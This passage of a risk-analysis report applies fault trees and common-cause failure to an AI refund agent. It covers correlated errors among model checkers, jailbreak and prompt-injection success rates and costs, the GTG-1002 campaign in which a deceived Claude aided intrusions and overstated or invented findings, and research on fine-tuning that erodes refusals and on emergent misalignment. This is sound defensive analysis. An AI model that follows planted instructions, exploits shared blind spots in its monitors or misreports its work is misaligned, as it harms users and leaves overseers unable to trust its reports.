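The diagram can also mislead analysts because all the causes pass through the same point. Each year 5 manipulated requests and 20,000 wrong answers reach the payment system, and the permission limit lets through about 1 per cent of the combined total. An analyst who applied that average to the manipulated requests would expect 0.015 wrongful payments a year from manipulation, but the correct figure is 0.3. The total for both causes would still be correct, so it would not reveal the mistake. If a barrier's strength depends on the cause, the retailer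 needs a separate bow-tie for each cause or separate figures within one diagram.

### Common-cause failure

When the well-written lie got past both the filter and the reviewer, that was a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, which means installing a second component in case the first fails. They trace the first guidance on modelling common-cause failures to WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study.

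The simplest model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of a component's failures, say 5 per cent, will affect its twin as well. American nuclear analysts more often use "alpha factors", which they estimate from a database of real failures. For a group of *m* similar components, the alpha factor for *k* is the share of failure events in which exactly *k* of them failed together:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

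In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for one category of motor-driven pump, both pumps in a pair fail from a shared cause in 1.07 per cent of failure events. If each pump fails once in 1,000 starts, this means both fail in about 21 starts in a million, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent.

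The figure also depends on what went wrong. The share rises to 3.47 per cent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat, and is 1.94 per cent for human error. Analysts can therefore revise an estimate once they know why the first component failed. Similarly, when NRC analysts assess a deficiency at a plant, they adjust the probability of common-cause failure for all the redundant components that the deficiency could have affected. If the retailer discovers that its filter misses manipulation written in Welsh, and its reviewer doesn't read Welsh, it should likewise raise its estimate of how often she misses it.

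Common-cause events at American nuclear plants have become rarer, which makes the alpha factors harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues report 164 events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. A retailer with a new AI agent also has few failures to count, and it lacks the decades of earlier records that nuclear analysts have.

Ma and colleagues also list redundant software as a source of common-cause failure. Two copies of an ordinary program will usually make the same mistake when given the same input, whereas two pumps of the same design are unlikely to wear out on the same night. The retailer might try to avoid this problem by using two different language models, one as the filter and the other in place of the evening reviewer. Whether that works depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

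### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

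The comparison with random choice probably makes the overlap look worse than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the overlap, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. But the retailer needs to know whether the two models fail together, and a tempting wrong answer can cause that just as a shared developer can.

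Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this holds for the retailer's task, replacing both models with more accurate ones would make each model fail less often, but the remaining failures would be more likely to coincide.

A filter approves or rejects items, which is not quite the same as answering leaderboard questions. Li and Hai (2026) tested this kind of judgment directly in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models check factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They knew which items were sound and which were flawed. For example, they had planted errors in some of the programs and confirmed that those programs failed their tests.

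To measure the overlap, Li and Hai assumed that each model gives every item a hidden score and approves the item if the score falls on the right side of a cut-off. Their "latent correlation" measures how closely two models' hidden scores move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Among downloadable models, pairs from different families averaged about 0.6 on flawed items. When they reran the same model with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation was 1.00.

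A correlation of 0.6 would remove much of the benefit of the retailer's second model. Suppose that model also misses 30 per cent of all manipulations. Li and Hai's equations then imply that it would miss about 73 per cent of those the filter missed, so the retailer should expect 0.73 wrongful payments a year instead of 0.3. If the retailer ran the filter's own model a second time, the correlation would be close to 1 and the second check would stop almost nothing, leaving about one wrongful payment a year, the same as with no reviewer.

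These figures are rough because Li and Hai measured mistakes on benchmark tasks, where nobody was trying to fool the models. A fraudster who looked for wording that worked on every model could make the models' mistakes more correlated.

### What this means when one model checks another

The retailer could add more models and let the majority decide. If their errors were independent, a large enough panel of models that were each right more than half the time would almost never be wrong. With correlated errors, the improvement stops at a limit. In Li and Hai's simplest case, with checkers of equal accuracy *p* and latent correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large panel is:

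ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the checkers are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the formula shows that the retailer can reduce the error rate only from 20 to about 14 per cent, however many checkers it adds.

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on a legal benchmark, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but correct models were often outvoted. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

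Voting can still work on some tasks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on an open-ended problem, wrong answers may differ from one another while right ones agree, so the right answer can win even if most of the models miss it. The retailer can't count on this because its check has only two possible answers, approve and reject, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

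*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that asking one model to reason in several different ways didn't help on competition mathematics. By the paper's formula, *N* correlated attempts are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is now the average correlation between the attempts' errors. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

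Buying models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors either. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that pairs from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike in their errors than other pairs.

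When there are three or more barriers, even knowing how often each pair fails together may not be enough to predict how often they all fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the wrongful refunds, and that within any pair the misses are unrelated. All three could miss the same refund between 0 and 25 per cent of the time, and the pairwise figures can't narrow that range. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models all failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 17 problems in a single-author company preprint, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. But an analyst who has only pairwise figures should treat the predicted rate of joint failure as possibly too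 low.

The retailer would do better to measure how often the second checker misses manipulations that the filter has already missed. It could write 1,000 test manipulations and give the checker only the 100 or so that get past the filter. If the checker misses 73 out of 100, the figure for the tree is 73 per cent. People should decide which test refunds are wrongful, because a language model that marks the results may make the same errors it is supposed to count. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

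The retailer can also use barriers that work in different ways. The permission limit doesn't use the customer's message as input, so no wording in the message can bypass it. But the limit relies on the warehouse's parcel records, and so does the reviewer if she checks refunds against them. One false record could then get a refund past both barriers. An analyst can show this by putting "the parcel record is wrong" under both barriers in the fault tree, instead of including it in two separate failure rates.

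### What a tree cannot show

An event tree runs in one direction, but the retailer's system may contain loops. Suppose the retailer retrains its agent every month on the refunds the reviewer allowed. Each wrongful refund she misses becomes an example of a good decision, which makes the agent easier to manipulate the following month. The tree has no branch from the harm back to the initiating event, so the figure of 50 manipulations a year stays fixed. The analyst could draw a new tree each month with a higher figure, but only after noticing the loop. STPA is better suited to finding loops because its diagrams include feedback.

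Timing is also hard to represent because each branch records only whether a barrier worked. If the reviewer spots a wrongful refund an hour after the bank has sent the money, the barrier has failed even though her judgement was right. A rush of refunds can also weaken her check, as Christmas traffic weakened the nightly one. If she can read only 200 refunds an evening and a sale brings 1,000, she still catches 70 per cent of the wrongful ones she reads but misses 86 per cent of all the wrongful refunds. The analyst can draw a separate tree for sale days, but could not tell from the original tree that one is needed.

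Fixed failure rates also don't account for attackers who learn. Once a fraudster finds a story that the filter misses, he can use it every day and share it with others, while the filter's failure rate in the retailer's tree is still only 10 per cent.

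## Jailbreaks and planted instructions

An attacker can either jailbreak a language model as its user or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. Both are initiating events, but in a prompt injection the user may be the victim. Analysts need to treat the two separately because they harm different people first and call for different barriers.

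### Who suffers first

A jailbreak often gives the attacker only information. Harm comes later, to someone else, and only if the attacker manages to use that information. PRA for AI gives an example in which the initiating event includes both the jailbreak and "subsequent use of the AI by a hostile actor". Including the later use matters because government testers jailbreak models as part of their job without harming anyone. Hoffmann counts attacks and misuse as separate mechanisms but notes that people often attack a system in order to misuse it.

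Suppose instead that one of the retailer's customers has her own AI agent, which can read her email and pay with her card. She asks it to arrange a return. One of the web pages it opens contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and sends her card details to a stranger. Her request was proper, but the agent harmed her using the authority she had given it.

The company that runs a model can ban a jailbreaker's account. If planted instructions make a customer's agent send her card details to an attacker, banning the customer would only punish the victim, and the attacker may not have an account. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also helps less against planted instructions than against jailbreaks, because customers have good reasons to ask an agent to send card details to a shop. Requiring the agent to get the customer's approval before it sends them would help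 more.

Some cases combine features of jailbreaks and planted instructions. The fraudster who types a command into the delivery notes of his own order is planting instructions, but he is also the retailer's customer, so the retailer can ban him. Usage of the terms also varies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak, and "indirect" prompt injection for planted instructions.

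### Many attempts at a low success rate

To estimate how many attacks succeed in a year, an analyst multiplies three figures:

successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt

The retailer's agent faced 2,000 manipulation attempts a year, of which 50 (2.5 per cent) succeeded. If 2,000 customers each tried once, 50 of them would succeed. If 20 fraudsters each tried 100 times, there would still be 50 successes in total, but about 18 of the 20 fraudsters would succeed at least once.

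That difference matters whenever one success is enough, as it is for the stalker who wants an address. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

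| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A supplier's claim that its model "resists 99 per cent of attacks" therefore gives little assurance to a retailer whose attackers can keep trying. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one set of jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model. An attacker can make up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

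Identity checks can reduce the number of attackers, bans reduce the number of attempts each one gets, and training the model lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the retailer bans a customer after 10 failed attempts, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance each time has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban. With ten accounts, he can make 100 attempts again. An attacker can also get many attempts from a single planted instruction, for instance by hiding it in a knowledge base that all of a company's agents consult.

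The number of attackers is the hardest figure to find. Malpedia, an online index of malware research, attaches 37 group labels to a misuse report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in September 2026. This is at best a rough minimum, because the report covers only groups that Anthropic noticed and chose to write about.

### When the attempts aren't independent

The formula underestimates attackers who reuse wording that has worked or who learn from their failures. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found signs of such learning. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on the two models, covering 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of three other models confirmed each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes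 came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries. The panel's members may share blind spots, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between kinds of attack.

Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 planted-instruction attacks from its 2026 "arenas" to test Astra on coding, computer use and tool use. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5 per cent. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, each attempt would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be about 45 per cent. But the average would also be 8.5 per cent if attacks always worked in 8.5 per cent of the scenarios and never worked in the rest,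 and it would then stay at 8.5 per cent even after 100 attempts. An analyst needs the results for each scenario to tell which case is closer to the truth.

Some harms require many successful jailbreaks. OpenAI says it worries less about a single dangerous answer on biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated help, tailored to their problems, over many steps. If the attacker needs answers to ten questions and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, getting all ten will take about 100 attempts on average, which gives the company time to notice the attacker.

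A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so it removes much of the protection that refusals provide in a task with many steps. It is a common-cause failure, since the same weakness defeats the refusal at every step. If the jailbreak works three times in four, an attacker needs only about 13 attempts on average to get ten requests answered. Testers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks and measure the effort needed to find one.

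### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its experts pose as attackers and try to break companies' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says these experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards.

An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness to get one model to answer dangerous biology requests. The same kind of test on another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the difference to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

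Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere. The retailer therefore can't assume that a model which resists experts for seven hours on pathogens will hold out for even a few minutes against a fraudster seeking a refund. These times also don't apply to models that anyone can download, because users can cheaply train the refusals away.

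More recent tests don't show the time needed to develop a jailbreak continuing to rise. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI says it fixed those specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

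The difference between six hours and seven doesn't show a trend, because one test covered cyberattacks and the other biology, and the testers may have become faster. Automation also makes expert hours a less reliable measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can build something similar, jailbreaking will depend more on computing power than on skill.

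*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a tool that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and their cost estimates assume the attacker uses the tool.

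Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 across every subject the researchers tested cost $58, and jailbreaking it for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 estimate is compatible with AISI's success against GPT-5.6 within hours. It is the estimated cost for a low-effort attacker who relies on FAR.AI's tool, while AISI used experts and tested versions that OpenAI was still repairing. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Because a skilled team might spend far less than $14,000 to break a model that looks unbreakable to a beginner, an analyst should choose the figure that matches the attacker in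 the scenario.

An attacker who wants information that any advanced model could provide will also try several models. For that scenario, the analyst should use the difficulty of breaking the weakest model the attacker can reach, even if most people use a stronger one. The retailer's fraudster, however, must target the retailer's agent, because only that agent can pay him.

None of these tests measures harm. A tester may count an answer as a success even if it is wrong, or if a novice couldn't follow it. An easy jailbreak makes the initiating event more frequent, but the analyst still has to estimate how many jailbreakers would get any further toward causing harm.

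### How often planted instructions work

Planted instructions are harder to block than a user's own because an agent has to read outside material to do its job. OpenAI tested both kinds of attack with GPT-Red, a model trained to invent them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of those hidden in content that agents process.

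Models have improved quickly on these tests. On an older test, which hid attacks in search results and the output of other tools, the score out of 1 rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since retired that test as too easy. Against GPT-Red's hidden attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77 per cent for Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra.

That last improvement probably overstates Astra's gain in robustness, because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra as well as to test it. In Gray Swan's test, which used attacks from outside OpenAI, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra. That is about a threefold drop, compared with an 18-fold drop against OpenAI's own attacker.

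The retailer also can't count on a more capable model to solve the problem. AISI and Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The GPT-5.6 results fit this pattern. Hidden attacks succeeded 2.94 per cent of the time against Luna, the cheapest model in the family, slightly less often than against the flagship. For jailbreaks, AISI says that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

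### The cost of refusing more

A company could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a safeguard's success rate means little without its rate of wrongful refusals. OpenAI publishes both rates for biology questions, based on tests of the model without its separate monitoring systems.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to severe requests | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
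| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

"Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and dangerous uses. From Sol to Astra, unsafe answers to the most severe requests nearly disappeared, while wrongful refusals doubled.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are severe and the rest are harmless. At these rates, Astra would give 5 or 6 fewer unsafe answers than Sol and refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests, or about 2,000 for each unsafe answer prevented. That might be worthwhile if the answer could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if it merely repeated a textbook. The test questions aren't a sample of ordinary use, so the real numbers could be very different.

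Astra does better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also credits new training methods for its progress on cyber jailbreaks. In the company's tests, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

A company can also reduce the harm from wrongful refusals. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this hinders legitimate users. OpenAI lets these users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The retailer could also pass suspicious refund requests to a person instead of rejecting them.

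### From a jailbreak to a break-in: GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

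The initiating event was a jailbreak. The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and it accepted the job. They had also built software that divided the attack into small tasks, so a safeguard that examined one request at a time would see little sign of harm. The attack then proceeded in several steps, with people making the main decisions.

| Step | What Claude did | What people did |
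|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Getting in | Mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code | Approved the attack |
| Spreading | Collected login credentials and tested where they worked | Authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
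| Handing over | Wrote records of the whole operation | Apparently passed access to other teams |

In an example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Stealing data from a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's. The group mostly used standard, freely available security tools. Claude's contribution was to run them against many targets at once and interpret the results.

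Claude's errors slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained working credentials when it hadn't, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nobody designed this obstacle, and it will weaken as models become more accurate. OpenAI, for instance, reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol.

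Detection was the barrier that finally worked. Anthropic says it detected the group because the activity was sustained, but doesn't specify which signal it noticed first. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. In an event tree, detection would count as a success for the targets the group hadn't yet entered and a failure for the handful it had. Anthropic has since improved its cyber classifiers and begun building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

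This account calls for caution. Anthropic is the only source for most of it, and has a commercial interest in the subject because it recommends Claude for defence against such attacks. It names no victims, gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and publishes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group. It suggests the case probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models too, but admits it can see only how people use Claude.

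The best-known figure, that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, is also an estimate. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which arrived at several per second. A person could not have typed each request at that speed, but an ordinary script can be just as fast, and the group's own software managed the sequence of the attack. The percentage also depends on what counts as work, since choosing a target and approving a break-in take minutes but the attack could not have happened without them.

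The case shows that the whole pathway can happen, but not how frequently. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused before it accepted the work, or how many other groups tried and gave up. It also doesn't estimate how many of the 30 organisations the same operators could have entered without Claude, which a risk analyst would need to know to calculate the model's uplift.

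## Fine-tuning and other changes to a model in use

The retailer's event tree is based on the assumption that its support agent stays the same all year. Suppose that the retailer fine-tunes the agent on 6,000 old support chats so that it sounds more like the human staff. The change causes customers no immediate loss, but the old agent resisted 97.5 per cent of attempts to manipulate it, and nobody has measured the new one. If the new agent resists only 90 per cent, 200 of the 2,000 attempts a year will succeed instead of 50, and the expected number of wrongful payments will rise from 0.3 a year to 1.2. The filter may also do worse, because the new agent words its requests differently. If the filter misses 30 per cent of manipulated requests instead of 10 per cent, the expected number of wrongful payments will rise further, to 3.6 a year.

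A change to a model is therefore an unusual initiating event, because it may cause no harm itself, but the analyst's estimates then describe a system that is no longer in use. Even the permission limit, which runs on separate software, may fail more often if different kinds of fraud now reach it. The safeguard is to run a new round of tests after the model changes.

### Who makes the change

| Change | Who makes it | Who may not know | How to undo it |
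|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's fine-tuning | The retailer, using its own data | The developer, which tested only the original model | Go back to the original |
| Provider's update | The developer | The retailer, unless the developer announces it | The developer restores the old version |
| Edit to standing instructions | Anyone who can edit the text the model reads before each conversation | Whoever tested the model with the old text | Restore the old text |
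| Modification of open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | The developer, and people who use the modified copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found about 2,700 published derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some people modify weights to remove refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe an earlier experiment in which the original models refused every unsafe instruction and the modified ones refused about 1 per cent. If an attacker can get such a copy, an analyst shouldn't count refusals as a barrier.

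### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for a small Llama 2 model. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the training data still left GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate at 20 to 22 per cent.

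Those models are now old, but Fraser and colleagues found the same effect in two newer small models. They trained 150 versions and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. Each ordinary dataset made both models more harmful. When they instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the harm came from the unfamiliar content or style of the data rather than from fine-tuning itself. The retailer's old chats would be unfamiliar in this way because people wrote them.

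### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals do harm only when somebody makes a harmful request. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned model could also give harmful answers to innocent questions, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

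They also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset produced the effect, as Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. This result suggested that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to its flaws. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

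The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's team reported a rate of about 20 per cent on eight questions it chose because they had drawn interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They counted the effect only where the model trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 and 4.4 points in its two runs, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.0 and 1.2. Three other models showed the effect in one run.

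Other training data can affect smaller models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets, which included incorrect advice as well as insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, using only test items from outside the subject of the training data. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that took place:

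shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly 20 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent after, the shift is 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
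| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Models trained on correct answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Both results can be right. The eight models in the table have at most 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning them on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, and most of their misalignment came from other datasets.

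The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging but does not show that new models are immune. The training method that Domingues and colleagues used may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual internal design, and Gemma-4-31B still changed a great deal on deception.

### Why the effect spreads

The leading explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from their training text. Training a model on insecure code strengthens its tendency to imitate the kind of character who would write such code, and so also that character's other habits.

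Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential feature was usually most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

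Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying one of them produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such a structure was present before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause of the misalignment.

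Some of the misalignment researchers measure after fine-tuning may come from more ordinary damage to the model than a change of persona. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and found that 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. The experiments with features show that a persona can cause misalignment, but it may not explain every bad answer from a fine-tuned model.

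### Reversing it, or only hiding it

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Training the misaligned model instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent.

Recovery may not always be so easy. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make a model misaligned again after it had recovered.

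Stopping training early may work better than repairing the model later. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93 per cent of the intended task on average before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the researchers could have stopped in time and kept at least 90 per cent of task performance. Stopping in time requires saving and testing versions of the model during training, which a customer who fine-tunes through a developer's service may be unable to do.

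A repaired model can also pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in some situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The model trained on 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when it was asked to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the training data. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate with Python formatting was still 22 per cent.

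The same thing happened when they trained a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. They also found that the educational control in the original study was less harmless than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The retailer's tests should therefore include questions that look like its training chats.

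### Whether ordinary fine-tuning does harm

One objection is that thousands of organisations fine-tune models and most notice nothing wrong, and much of the evidence supports this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference in safety. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), a model gave harmful answers 5.33 per cent of the time before it was trained on Alpaca, the dataset Qi and colleagues used, and 7.33 per cent of the time afterwards.

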